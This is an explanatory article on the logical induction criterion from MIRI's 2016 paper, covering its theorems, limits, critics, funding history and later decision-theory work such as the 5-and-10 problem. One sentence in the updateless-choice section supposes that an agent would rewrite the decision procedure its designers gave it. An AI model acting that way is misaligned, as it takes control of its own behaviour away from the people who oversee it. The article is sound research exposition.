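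A logical inductor is also non-dogmatic in the limit. Its credence in a claim doesn't approach 0 if the axioms can't refute the claim, and doesn't approach 1 if they can't prove it. Otherwise, the inductor would lose to a trader like the one that buys each new share at half the last price. Its credence can get closer to 0 for more complicated claims. If the axioms can't refute a claim and the shortest program that prints it is k bits long, the limiting credence is at least C × 2^(−k), where C is the same positive number for every such claim.

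Theories with infinitely many axioms, such as standard set theory, need a stronger guarantee. A reasoner who gave each axiom an independent credence of 1/2 would give the first ten together about 1/1,000, and all of them together 0. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if set theory is consistent, a logical inductor who starts from pure logic, with no axioms about sets, ends up with a credence above 0 in all of set theory's axioms together.

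A logical inductor that reasons from Peano's axioms also never becomes certain that they are consistent, because the axioms, if consistent, can't prove their own consistency. But it does become confident that no proof up to any given length ends in a contradiction. If the nth claim is "no proof of at most 10^n characters ends in a contradiction", the probability the inductor assigns to that claim on day n approaches 1 as n grows. The same holds if the lengths grow much faster, as long as a program can compute them.

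### Ahead of the proofs

The last example illustrates a general theorem. If a fast program lists an endless series of theorems, the reasoner's credence in the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Take a very slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, and suppose the axioms are too weak to prove this in general. Running the program on input n proves the claim for that input, but may take far longer than n days. For large enough n, the reasoner is still confident of the claim by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who saw enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas confirmed to start trusting new ones.

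The trader behind this theorem waits until a share in the day's claim costs less than, say, $0.95, buys one, waits for the proof, and then looks for another claim below that price. It gains at least $0.05 each time and never risks more than $1.00, but the wait can be very long. Suppose the first claim takes 1 day to prove, the second 10 days, the third 100, and so on. If the trader buys a share in the third claim on day 3, it pays off on day 100. If the trader then buys a share in the 100th claim, it pays off on day 10^99. A cleverer trader could profit faster, as the paper points out, but the criterion sets no deadline for either trader.

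The reasoner also learns how claims relate to each other before she can prove or disprove any of them. Suppose a fast program lists groups of seven claims, and exactly three claims in each group are true. Her credences in each group will eventually add up to about 3, even if she has no idea which three are true.

When a list has no pattern that an efficient trader could find, the reasoner falls back on frequencies. In the formal example, its credence that the Ack(n,n)th digit of pi is a 7 should be about 10% for large n. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. In its usual form, Ack(n,n) is 3, 7 and 61 for the first three values of n, and the fourth is far too long to write out. The example is usually given with the nth digit instead, which is wrong if taken literally. A program can calculate the nth digit in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of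 n, so an efficient trader could calculate it by day n, and the reasoner's credence would have to approach 0 or 1 accordingly.

The price of "the Ack(n,n)th digit of pi is a 7" must approach $0.10. If it kept falling to $0.07, a trader could exploit the market by buying at that price, never holding more than one unsettled share. For every hundred shares, it would spend $7 and collect about $10. If the price kept rising to $0.13, a similar trader could exploit the market by selling.

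This argument assumes that the digits are pseudorandom, which nobody has proved. Pseudorandom here means that a tenth of the claims are true in the long run, both overall and in every infinite selection that an efficient method could make, even one that looks at the reasoner's probabilities.

A series of theorems meets this condition trivially, because every claim in any selection from it is true. The theorem about provable patterns is therefore a special case of the theorem about frequencies. According to MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the result, Garrabrant arrived at logical induction by trying to combine these two abilities, which MIRI's earlier algorithms had only separately.

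### Calibration

The guarantee is about long-run averages over a list of claims that can each be proved or refuted. If the reasoner gives about 80% credence to infinitely many claims on the list, and the fraction of those that are true converges, then it converges to about 80%.

Calibration is easy to fake. A reasoner whose 80% claims come true too rarely can give 80% to some claims she is sure of to raise the average. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove the stronger result that no efficient method can select an infinite part of the list on which a logical inductor's credences are too high or too low on average, as long as that average converges.

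A reasoner's probabilities can sometimes look badly calibrated even when they are the best available. Suppose a list of claims comes in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each block has its own far-off digit of pi. All the claims in a block are true if its digit is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't calculate these digits should give each claim 50%. But if the fourth block is true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 claims are true, and if the fifth block is then false, at most about 10% of the first 11,111 are. Her record is far from 50% at both points, although no efficient reasoner could have done better.

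A separate theorem ensures that her credences approach 50% here too, if the digits are hard to predict. She can be sure only that her average calibration error will repeatedly come close to zero, and it may be far from zero in between.

### Credences about her own credences

The reasoner's credences about her own prices become accurate for any list of claims that a fast program can produce. For example, if n is large enough and her price for the nth claim on day n is $0.75, then on that day she is almost certain that the price is between $0.70 and $0.80.

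A logical inductor can handle even sentences about its own probabilities. The paper describes a friend with a brain scanner who asks how likely you think this claim is: "At 10 a.m. tomorrow you will give this claim a probability below 80%." If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability is too high for it to be true, but if you become confident that it is false, your probability is low enough to make it true. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below. A logical inductor's probabilities for a list of such sentences also approach 80%.

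It is harder to define what it means for a reasoner to trust her later beliefs. One condition is that her credence today should equal the average of her possible later credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she expects to be more confident next week, she should already be more confident now. Logical inductors come to meet this condition for any list of claims that a fast program can produce.

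*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* shows with an example that meeting this condition is not enough for trust. Suppose a reasoner has credence 1/2 in A. She is sure that by next week she will have worked out whether A is true, but also that she will then react insanely, rejecting A if it is true and believing it if it is false. Her expected future credence is still 1/2, so she meets the condition even though she doesn't trust her later self.

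A better condition is that if she learned her credence in A would later be above 95%, she would give A at least about 95% now. Formal systems can't meet the corresponding condition for their own proofs. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, axioms strong enough for arithmetic can't prove that whatever follows from them is true unless they are inconsistent.

Even for credences, the condition needs a restriction. Consider the sentence "next week my credence in this sentence will be below 95%". If the reasoner learned that her credence would be 95% or more, she would know the sentence is false and should give it a credence near 0. The theorem therefore covers only what she would believe if she learned her later credence to a limited precision. With this restriction, the reasoner also comes to trust her later beliefs in a timely manner, and "later" can mean any future day that a program can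 calculate quickly enough.

### No computable deadline

None of these theorems comes with a date. Someone who runs a logical inductor might hope for a rule f that takes a claim A and a margin ε and gives a day with the following property: if A is a theorem, its price is above 1 − ε on every later day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute such a rule, for any logical inductor whose axioms are strong enough to describe computer programs. With such a rule, a program could determine whether any given sentence is a theorem, which is known to be impossible. It would work like this:

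1. Given a sentence A, the program runs two searches side by side. The proof search goes through all possible proofs, looking for one that proves A. The price search goes through all days and all margins ε = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, looking for a day after f(A, ε) on which the price of A is 1 − ε or less.
2. If A is a theorem, the proof search succeeds. The price search can't succeed, because the price of a theorem stays above 1 − ε after day f(A, ε).
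3. If A is not a theorem, the proof search never succeeds. But non-dogmatism implies that the price of A approaches a number below 1, say 0.97. It is then below 0.98 on every late enough day, so the price search succeeds with ε = 1/50.
4. Exactly one search succeeds, whatever A is, and the program knows from which one it is whether A is a theorem.

Logical induction shares this weakness with simply waiting for proofs. For much the same reason, no program can compute an upper limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof, so a mathematician who waits for one can't know how long it might take. Still, a user who sees a low probability for a conjecture has no general way to know whether the reasoner has found evidence against it or just needs more time.

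### Any one day can be wrong

If two series of prices differ on only finitely many days, either both meet the logical induction criterion or neither does. "Logical Induction" calls this closure under finite perturbations. For example, a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices on day 23 are changed to zero, including the price of "1+1=2", or if its prices on the first trillion days are replaced with random numbers.

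Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. Exploiting a market requires unlimited gains, and a trader can make only a limited amount on those days. The change might affect a trader that looks back at old prices, but another version of that trader could have the original prices built in.

The criterion therefore doesn't constrain the credences on any single day. Non-dogmatism doesn't help, because it only concerns the limit. A logical inductor can be completely certain one day that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four, which is false, as long as it eventually corrects the error. The 2016 algorithm might avoid such errors in practice, but no theorem about logical inductors in general can guarantee this.

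Classical coherence tests each day's credences, but no reasoner who is uncertain about provable facts can pass. Garrabrant and colleagues found a test that a program can pass, though passing it guarantees nothing about the program's credences on any given day. That may be acceptable for a reasoner who will face endless similar questions, but it is much less useful to someone with one conjecture and a decision to make this week.

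### Whether it gives a usable method

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. They designed their criterion for only two, computability and resistance to efficient bookies, and proved that ten more follow. They count this as evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning. That leaves five properties, including efficiency.

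"Logical Induction" describes its algorithm's running time as "abysmal". The market maker's search time depends partly on the order in which the algorithm goes through the traders and possible prices, which the paper doesn't specify. More computing time per day should let the prices converge in fewer days, but the paper leaves open how much faster a given increase would make them converge.

Garrabrant and colleagues hoped for an indirect benefit. Nobody can run Solomonoff's method either, but its basic idea of combining experts is common in practical statistics and machine learning. They suggested trying something similar for logic, starting with a narrow domain and a collection of very fast traders. One could then search for prices at which the traders would hardly trade, using a standard approximation method such as gradient descent, which improves a set of numbers by many small adjustments.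 They wrote that whether the resulting program would learn to respect logical patterns "is an empirical question, and it remains to be tested."

### Whether it explains how to act

An agent with limited time has to decide which questions to think about. Someone interested in Goldbach's conjecture would want the agent to concentrate on claims that might prove or refute it, but there is no obvious way to steer the 2016 algorithm towards them. The paper suggests that a separate program could direct the effort, using a partly trained logical inductor to estimate which other facts are likely to be relevant, though it calls such ideas purely speculative.

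Counterpossibles, claims about what would be true if something impossible were true, are also unsolved. Since Fermat's last theorem was proved in 1994, we can derive 1 = 2 by assuming the theorem is false. In 1993, a mathematician might have said instead that if the theorem were false, unusual (non-modular) elliptic curves would exist, and that answer still seems more reasonable.

A logical inductor might give this sort of answer for a while. Until the deductive process has ruled out every world in which Fermat's last theorem is false, the reasoner may have credences about what such worlds are like, and these may well be sensible if the proof takes a long time. Her answer would be her credence in A on the supposition that B is true, which is her credence in "A and B" divided by her credence in B.

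But early on, this division can give absurd results. If she hasn't yet learned how "and" works for these claims, she might give 0.12 to "A and B" and only 0.01 to B, and the result would be 1,200%. (The paper caps it at 100%.)

One theorem guarantees that a logical inductor's credences conditional on B are themselves those of a logical inductor whose axioms include B. This doesn't help with counterpossibles. If B contradicts the other axioms, no plausible worlds remain once the deductive process has exposed the contradiction. No trader can then make unlimited gains, so any prices meet the criterion. An agent needs sensible answers about the actions it won't take, but the guarantee is empty in those cases.

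### Whether it sets a standard for good credences

Logical induction comes closest to succeeding here. It explains why 90% is a bad credence for an unpredictable digit of pi being a 7, without requiring the reasoner to know the digits. If she kept paying $0.90 for shares that are worth $1 when such a digit is a 7, a trader could sell her a hundred for $90 and pay back about $10. If she kept selling them at $0.10 instead, a trader would roughly break even.

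A standard like this can be useful even if nobody can run the algorithm. MIRI gives the example of an AI system that tries to learn what a person wants by watching her play chess. If the system assumes she knows all the consequences of her moves, it will conclude from a losing move that she wanted to lose. A formal model of a reasoner who hasn't worked everything out would allow for the more likely explanation that she made a mistake.

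Solomonoff's theory offered an ideal method for handling uncertainty about observations but not about mathematics. In 2016, MIRI wrote that logical induction "closes this gap", while Garrabrant and colleagues themselves called it a "partial solution". The more modest description is better, because logical induction is incomplete even as a standard.

Logical inductors don't meet Gaifman's demand for certainty about general claims, but Sawin and Demski proved that no program with their other properties could. The unsolved problem of old evidence is more serious. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory, and they rightly counted it in Einstein's favour when he showed that general relativity explained it. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would have considered every possible theory from the start and already taken Mercury into account, so finding that a theory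 explains an old fact could never raise her confidence in it. Logical inductors do get better at finding patterns in what they have already seen, but they do it by trying every efficient method in turn. The paper concedes that this explains little about how a reasoner could come up with a good new theory.

The criterion also doesn't determine how much a particular proof should change a particular credence. Yitang Zhang's proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than some fixed number seems to make the twin prime conjecture more likely, and Garrabrant and colleagues open their paper by asking how much more likely. Their theorems don't determine the amount, since two logical inductors can respond to Zhang's proof in completely different ways on the day it arrives.

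## How the result was received

Writers on two widely read blogs discussed logical induction within weeks of its publication in September 2016. Yuan explained it on the n-Category Café, a group blog about mathematics, physics and philosophy, and hoped that more mathematicians would take an interest. In October, Aaronson (2016), a computer scientist who studies the limits of computation, brought it to a wider audience in *Stuff That’s Happened*. He wrote that readers of his blog kept asking how anyone could sensibly assign a probability to a claim about a far-off digit of pi. He hoped the paper would get the attention it deserved from mathematicians, logicians, economists and AI researchers.

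Neither post set out to assess the proofs. An online commenter who doubted that MIRI was worth its budget also objected that the enthusiasm came from people already in its circle. He had a point about Yuan, who had been an unpaid intern at MIRI in 2013 and had occasionally tutored its staff for pay. Aaronson had never worked with MIRI, but he wasn't a complete outsider. Garrabrant and colleagues thank him for comments and credit his 2013 essay with partly inspiring their approach. The essay argued that logical uncertainty can't be understood without complexity theory.

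### What mathematicians wanted from it

The most searching early discussion took place under Yuan's post. David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, was interested in why mathematicians come to believe conjectures they can't prove. He quoted the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional spaces. According to Morgan, experts had no shared opinion on it until William Thurston made it part of a much broader conjecture. Thurston's evidence didn't bear directly on the Poincaré conjecture, but most experts came to believe both.

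Corfield thought that much of mathematicians' confidence in unproved claims comes from analogies. Leonhard Euler, for example, found the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … by treating sin(x)/x as if it were a polynomial with infinitely many roots. He had no proof that this was allowed, and the theorem that justifies it came much later. Corfield wanted to know what had made the analogy seem trustworthy, and he expected very little help from an algorithm that can't focus on a particular conjecture.

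Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied that a logical inductor does learn some analogies. Suppose a fast program lists two series of claims that are hard to decide, and the nth claim in one series usually has the same truth value as the nth claim in the other. The inductor's credences in the two claims will then converge, except where it has found a way to predict the differences. The mathematician Mike Shulman found this philosophically interesting but doubted that many real analogies could be written as two matching lists.

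Benson-Tilsen agreed and offered a more general argument. If mathematicians' creative leaps follow some procedure that a fast program could carry out, then some trader uses that procedure, and the inductor's credences must eventually be at least as accurate as the mathematicians' guesses. This is true, but it applies to every skill that a fast program could have, so it doesn't explain analogy in particular. It also doesn't establish how long the inductor would take to become that accurate. Yuan suggested that how people use analogies is a question for cognitive science, and that the paper was about how an ideal but limited mathematician should reason.

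Corfield also gave a small calculation that bears on the problem of old evidence. Someone has derived a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and she is 50% sure that it is right. A friend points out that if she sets the height to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. She already knew the area of a ring, but she didn't know that her formula implied it. A correct formula must pass this test. Suppose she also gave a credence of 10% to the possibility that her formula is wrong and passes anyway. Her new credence is then

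0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 83%.

Ordinary conditioning works here because she was uncertain about what her own formula implied. It even gives an exact answer to the kind of question Garrabrant and colleagues ask about Zhang's theorem and the twin prime conjecture. But the answer depends entirely on the 10%, which she has to get from her experience with wrong formulas.

### Leifer's objection

Matt Leifer, a physicist, argued in the comments on Aaronson's post that the paper solves a pseudo-problem. The Dutch book argument seems to require logical omniscience if it forbids any bet that is in fact certain to lose, but Leifer had always read it as forbidding only bets that the agent *believes* are certain to lose. On his reading, a mathematician can bet on the Riemann hypothesis at any odds, even if it is a theorem, as long as she doesn't know that it is.

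The same goes for the other laws of probability. Leifer would require the credence in "A or B" to be the sum of the credences in A and B only if the agent believes that A and B exclude each other. He gave the example of someone betting on whether the next car round the corner will be red or green. She adds the two credences, and then a red car with green racing stripes appears. He thought we can always be wrong in this way about how claims relate, even in mathematics. He accepted that this undermines the standard mathematics of probability, but he thought the mathematics was at fault.

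Benson-Tilsen pointed out in his reply that this is close to what Hacking had proposed in 1967. Eells had already found the weakness in it, which is that a rule that penalises a reasoner only for conflicts with what she knows gives her no reason to find out more. Garrabrant and colleagues also object that such rules give her no guidance until she recognises an implication.

For example, a reasoner might consider one far-off digit of pi after another, and give each a 90% credence of being a 7. Long afterwards she calculates each digit and corrects her credence in it. About a tenth of the digits turn out to be 7s, but she keeps giving 90% to the next one forever. Leifer's rule permits this, because she never accepts a bet that she believes is certain to lose, and her credences respect every logical relation she knows of.

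Leifer, a subjective Bayesian, could accept this consequence. He wrote that no situation requires every rational agent to reason inductively, whether about cars or digits. He compared logical induction to de Finetti's theorem about exchangeability. Someone who thinks the order of observations is irrelevant will normally come to expect the future to match past frequencies, but she doesn't have to think the order is irrelevant. Leifer argued that logical induction similarly describes one structure an agent's beliefs might have.

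The comparison is not quite right. We can tell from someone's beliefs alone whether she treats the order of observations as irrelevant, but whether a reasoner meets the logical induction criterion also depends on what the deductive process goes on to prove. Benson-Tilsen made a similar point when he said that credences about mathematics have an objective standard, since each claim is provable, refutable or neither, whatever anyone thinks of it.

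His reply has its own weakness, though. A reasoner can meet the logical induction criterion despite errors on any finite number of days, so the criterion also doesn't determine what credence she should hold on the day before she recognises an implication. It does rule out being wrong in the same way forever, which Leifer's rule allows.

Another commenter, Corey, objected that betting isn't the only argument for the laws of probability. A theorem of the physicist Richard Cox derives them from a few conditions on any system that measures plausibility with real numbers, and it leads to the same demand for omniscience. Leifer could presumably weaken Cox's conditions as he weakened the Dutch book argument, by applying them only to the logical relations the agent recognises. Corey's better point was that somebody designing an artificial reasoner has to decide which credences it will compute, and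 isn't helped by hearing that any credences are acceptable if the reasoner sees nothing wrong with them.

Leifer didn't reply in the thread. He was right that rational people needn't be logically omniscient, and that the betting argument for requiring omniscience has been stated too strongly. But this only removes the old answer to which credences are good. The only standard left in his view is consistency as the reasoner judges it, so anyone who thinks 90% is a bad credence for those digits still needs another answer.

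Benson-Tilsen conceded that the criterion "does not seem particularly Bayesian", and said he and others were still looking for a philosophically cleaner way to understand it. He hoped someone would eventually solve the whole problem within Bayesian theory, perhaps by having a reasoner start with an easily computed distribution and update it on the results of longer calculations.

### Publication

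MIRI said in the autumn of 2016 that it was submitting the full paper to journals. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, appeared in 2017 at TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge that brings together computer scientists, economists and philosophers. It leaves out the proofs and the construction of the algorithm, and its title uses "logical non-omniscience", a term more familiar to philosophers.

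It also compares the approach with epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief. Logicians in that field had already modelled agents who don't know all the consequences of what they believe. They usually add a symbol to the language for "the agent knows that". Logical induction doesn't need one, because arithmetic can already express claims about the reasoner's credences.

### Two grants from Open Philanthropy

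Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, was more cautious than the bloggers. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about its research. It was not convinced that MIRI's approach to AI safety was worth more than other approaches, and it had found it hard to judge the work's technical quality. It also worried that a larger grant would look like an endorsement.

The papers the grant-maker had reviewed were older than the logical induction result. One of them, *Inductive Coherence*, described one of MIRI's two partial answers to logical uncertainty. The reviewers were unimpressed, and the grant-maker compared the papers to what an unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Nate Soares, who led MIRI and also co-wrote the 2016 paper, agreed that the proofs were easy. One had taken less than a week. He thought the hard part was noticing that respecting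 logical relations and following frequencies were separate abilities, and that the obvious ways of getting them didn't combine. This defence looks better in hindsight than it can have looked to the reviewers, because logical induction has both abilities.

Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, had spent over 100 hours trying to understand the case for MIRI's theoretical research and remained unpersuaded. Soares partly blamed his own explanations. The commenter who had complained about MIRI's circle found this hard to believe, because Dewey had worked with MIRI before and was about as sympathetic a judge as MIRI could find. The commenter bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable.

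He lost, and the money went to MIRI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a new grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, which it expected to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main new evidence was a "very positive review" of logical induction by an unnamed machine-learning researcher. Open Philanthropy said that the reviewer was interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding in the field, and that it had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it was less worried about appearing to endorse MIRI in particular.

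In explaining the grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that its advisers' opinions and arguments, taken together, still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. But it had become more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other work on AI safety. It also said that it would not generally make a grant of this size because of one good review, and that MIRI's history and distinctive perspective had counted too. The review is good evidence that at least one strong researcher outside MIRI admired the result, but much weaker evidence that the result would make AI systems safer, and Open Philanthropy didn't claim otherwise.

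### The debt to defensive forecasting

One technical criticism was that the paper should have mentioned defensive forecasting, a statistical method developed about a decade earlier. The method comes from a game played by Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality. In each round, Skeptic announces how many tickets on some event he would buy or sell at every possible price. Forecaster then names a probability, which serves as the price, and Reality reveals whether the event happened.

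The 2005 paper *Defensive forecasting* proves that if Skeptic's orders change continuously with the price, Forecaster can always prevent him from making money. Forecaster names a price at which Skeptic orders nothing, or an extreme price if no such price exists. *Predictions as statements and decisions* traces this result to the statistician Akimichi Takemura in 2004 and gives a version for events with many possible outcomes.

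This is essentially how the market maker in the 2016 algorithm sets its prices, and even the order of moves is the same.

The resemblance goes further than this one step. In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, Vovk (2007) describes the method as a way to turn laws of probability into forecasting algorithms. One such law is that events with a forecast of 70% should happen about 70% of the time. To apply the method, one describes a betting strategy that would make Skeptic rich if the forecasts broke this law. A forecaster who defeats that strategy must obey the law. Garrabrant and colleagues derive the properties of logical inductors in the same way.

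The survey of related work in *Logical Induction* covers philosophy, logic, statistics and AI, and credits a 2012 paper on prediction markets for the idea of treating beliefs as prices. It doesn't mention defensive forecasting. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017), which adapts logical inductors to the prediction of observations, acknowledges that work on defensive forecasting investigated similar ideas. It notes that those forecasts were single probabilities for the next yes-or-no event, while its own cover an entire infinite sequence of observations.

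For logical induction, the more important difference is when the bets are settled. In defensive forecasting, Reality settles each bet at the end of the round, so everyone knows how much money Skeptic has. A trader in the 2016 paper may have to wait indefinitely, so the paper needs plausible worlds and a budgeter, which defensive forecasting did not. The criticism is therefore fair as a complaint about credit, but it doesn't show that the main result was already known.

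### A reasoner who never changes her prices

Another criticism concerned the criterion itself. A researcher who writes under the name Diffractor found that an efficient trader can exploit a reasoner who holds a logical inductor's limiting credences from the first day, though one might expect her to pass any test that the inductor passes. She wouldn't count as a market under the paper's definition, because no program could compute her credences.

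A trader can make money even from perfect prices by betting on claims that the axioms leave undecided. Suppose these claims are independent, so that the axioms allow every combination of true and false. On the first day the trader buys a share in the first claim or its negation, whichever is cheaper. On each later day it adds the next claim or its negation, again choosing the cheaper combination, and buys a share in the whole combination. Since the prices are coherent and never change, each day's share costs at most half as much as the last, and the trader never spends more than $1.00. The axioms can't refute any of these combinations, so the trader's possible gains have no limit.

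The continuity rule forbids this trader because it switches abruptly when two prices are nearly equal, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't prove the result. Unlike a reasoner with fixed prices, a logical inductor can raise its prices to counter a trader that keeps buying in this way.

Some readers found this troubling, because it means that a logical inductor's credences move towards a state that the criterion itself would reject. Demski called the result puzzling but far from damning. He replied that one can relax the criterion to accept reasoners with constant prices, and that this makes little difference if one requires reasoners to be universal, meaning that they meet the criterion whichever deductive process they are given. The paper defines a logical inductor relative to one deductive process. Demski thought that this was a mistake, and that the interesting reasoners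 are the universal ones. The 2016 algorithm is universal.

According to Demski, any method of setting prices that meets the relaxed criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one. He credited the proof mostly to Sam Eisenstat, another researcher. But he stated the theorem from memory, said it might need further technical assumptions, and had not written it up when a reader later asked about it.

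Part of his reply doesn't depend on the unpublished theorem. Suppose two deductive processes begin with the same list of sentences, but one will eventually prove A and the other will refute it. On the first day a reasoner can't tell which one she has been given, so she must give A the same price in both cases. She will have to change that price in at least one of them. A reasoner with constant prices can therefore succeed only if someone has fitted her prices in advance to one particular body of mathematics, in which case she has nothing left to learn.

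## Follow-up research from 2017 on, and whether the problem was set aside

MIRI's researchers wanted a theory of belief mainly as a basis for a theory of decision. In a public Q&A in October 2016, one of them wrote that logical induction was already giving preliminary insights into decision theory (MIRI 2016). The group could now describe agents that used logical inductors to model the world, and in some cases these agents learned to have sane beliefs about their own actions. Soares was more guarded. He counted the result as serious progress on two, maybe three, of the five big problems he had named a year earlier, but called it "only one step" and said it was not a tool for aligning AI systems.

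The obvious design is an agent that uses a logical inductor to predict how well each action would turn out, then takes the action with the best prediction. In Benson-Tilsen's early version, *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, each trader predicts what the world would be like if the agent took a given action. Traders gain or lose money only on their predictions about the action the agent takes, but the agent uses all their predictions to compare its options. Benson-Tilsen thought this design "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals", which are false beliefs about what would follow from actions the agent doesn't take. In April 2017 Garrabrant showed how bad such beliefs could be and described a second obstacle that seemed harder to remove.

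### Five dollars or ten

In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent can take $5 or $10 and keeps whatever it takes. It faces this choice every day. Each time it asks its logical inductor for two estimates, the expected payoff if it takes $5 and the expected payoff if it takes $10, and takes $5 only if the first estimate is higher. It ought to take $10, but Garrabrant described a logical inductor that makes it take $5 forever. He modified the 2016 algorithm so that one trader starts with most of the money. Each day then goes as follows:

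1. The rich trader bets so heavily that the inductor expects about $5 from taking $5 and about $0 from taking $10.
2. The agent compares the two estimates and takes $5.
3. The trader's bets about taking $5 were accurate, so it loses nothing on them. Its bets about taking $10 are void, because the agent didn't take $10.
4. The trader still has its money and makes the same bets the next day.

Other traders can't correct the false estimate. Suppose a share of "the agent takes $10" costs $0.01, and a share of "the agent takes $10 and gets $10" costs $0.0001. The inductor's credence that taking $10 would bring in $10 is then only 1%. A trader who knows better can buy one share of the second claim and sell a hundredth of a share of the first. This costs nothing overall, and would earn $0.99 if the agent took the $10. But the agent takes $5, so both claims are false and the trader earns nothing.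 Since no trader makes money from the error, the inductor still meets the criterion.

This worst case doesn't show that an ordinary run of the algorithm would go wrong. Other researchers also pointed out that this particular agent is easy to repair. If the inductor respects simple logical relations and gives credence 1 to everything already proved, the agent will know that taking $10 yields $10. But Garrabrant's example still applies to harder decisions, in which the agent can't prove in time what an action would lead to and has to generalise from experience, which it lacks for actions it never takes.

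One remedy is to force the agent to experiment. Whenever its credence that it will take some action falls below, say, 1%, it must take that action. The rich trader then loses money on its bets about the $10, and the agent learns to take $10 about 99% of the time. But if a disastrous action is available, an agent that makes many decisions will take it about 1% of the time.

Garrabrant thought the larger problem was that an experiment can give misleading results. Suppose the agent also receives $100 multiplied by the inductor's credence that it will take $5. If it nearly always takes $5, this credence is about 99% and it earns about $104. On the rare days when it experiments with $10, the credence is still about 99%, so it earns about $109. It concludes that $10 is better and switches. The credence soon falls to about 1%, and the agent's earnings fall to about $11. Experimenting with $5 now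 earns it only about $6, so it never switches back.

The inductor's expectations depend on the agent's habits but not on its experiments. For the same reason, such an agent learns to betray an opponent of similar ability that is trying to imitate it, even though both would do better by cooperating.

### Choosing a policy before doing the calculation

The second obstacle arises when an agent already knows something that a predictor doesn't. Suppose a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent knows which it is, while the predictor doesn't but is otherwise much more powerful. The agent again takes $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, it also receives $100 multiplied by the predictor's credence that it would have taken $5 had the bit been 0. With a perfect predictor, two policies compare like this:

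| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take $10 | $10 | $10 | $10.00 |
| Take $5 if the bit is 0, and $10 if it is 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

An agent that had to choose a policy before learning the bit would choose the second. But this agent already knows the bit. If the bit is 0, there is no bonus, and $10 is more than $5. If the bit is 1, the agent can't change what it would have done if the bit were 0. So it takes $10 either way and gives up the bonus.

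Garrabrant considered the problem common, although the example looks contrived. If a poker player bets only on strong hands, her opponents soon learn what her bets mean, so she sometimes has to bluff, even if she loses money on that hand. People who may one day have a secret to keep have a similar reason to be evasive when they have nothing to hide.

Updateless decision theory deals with such cases by having the agent follow the policy that looked best before it learned anything. An ideal Bayesian who has learned the result of a coin toss can do this by going back to her prior, the credences she started with. If the agent has calculated the bit, it would need credences from before the calculation.

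A logical inductor has prices from earlier days, but they are a poor substitute for a prior because the criterion allows early prices to be absurd. An agent that uses prices from before it knew the result may also lose its ability to judge policies. Garrabrant wrote that nobody knew how to combine updateless choice with logical uncertainty, and that one attempt, using universal inductors, had not worked. Without a solution, an agent that expects to face such choices would prefer to rewrite its decision procedure, so its designers can't rely on it to keep the one they gave it.

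### What later work added

Some of the later research was about belief. Demski had shown that someone choosing which theorems to show a Bayesian reasoner can push her credences as far as he likes. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) lists his answer to this problem, "An Untrollable Mathematician", among its recent work on logical uncertainty. Demski credited the idea to Eisenstat. The reasoner assumes that a random process picks the sentences she is shown, and that every sentence not yet ruled out has at least some fixed chance of coming up next. When she sees "A implies B", she updates on the fact that this sentence came up, not just on its truth.

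However many consequences of A she sees, A itself could still come up next, so her credence in A can't fall below that fixed chance. The same reasoning applied to not-A keeps her credence in A from getting too close to 1. Both limits may be loose, but the result showed that a reasoner can update on proofs in a Bayesian way without letting whoever picks the proofs push her credence arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. This doesn't make her good at spotting patterns, which logical inductors are designed to do.

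MIRI's *April 2018 Newsletter* (2018) links to an illustrated version and reports that Garrabrant had presented logical induction at a workshop in economic theory.

Demski's "Radical Probabilism", from 2020, is more philosophical. The name comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who held that a rational person can change her credences without becoming certain of something and conditioning on it. A logical inductor's prices can also change in other ways, for instance when a trader finishes a calculation. Demski treated this as a lesson about rational belief in general. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, he granted that one could see the piece "as merely an explanation of the older logical induction result", but thought it pointed to an important shift in perspective.

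The theory of bounded inductive rationality, which Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer published in 2023, bears more directly on the 5-and-10 problem because it scores decisions instead of beliefs. It replaces traders with hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts a reward. Roughly, a rational agent has to keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis that predicts more than the agent expects to get, and follow those whose recommendations yield at least the predicted reward. One such hypothesis recommends taking the $10 and predicts a reward of $10. An agent that kept taking the $5 would have to test this hypothesis and would find that it is correct. The theory still relies on trial and error, so it offers little protection where a single mistake could be fatal.

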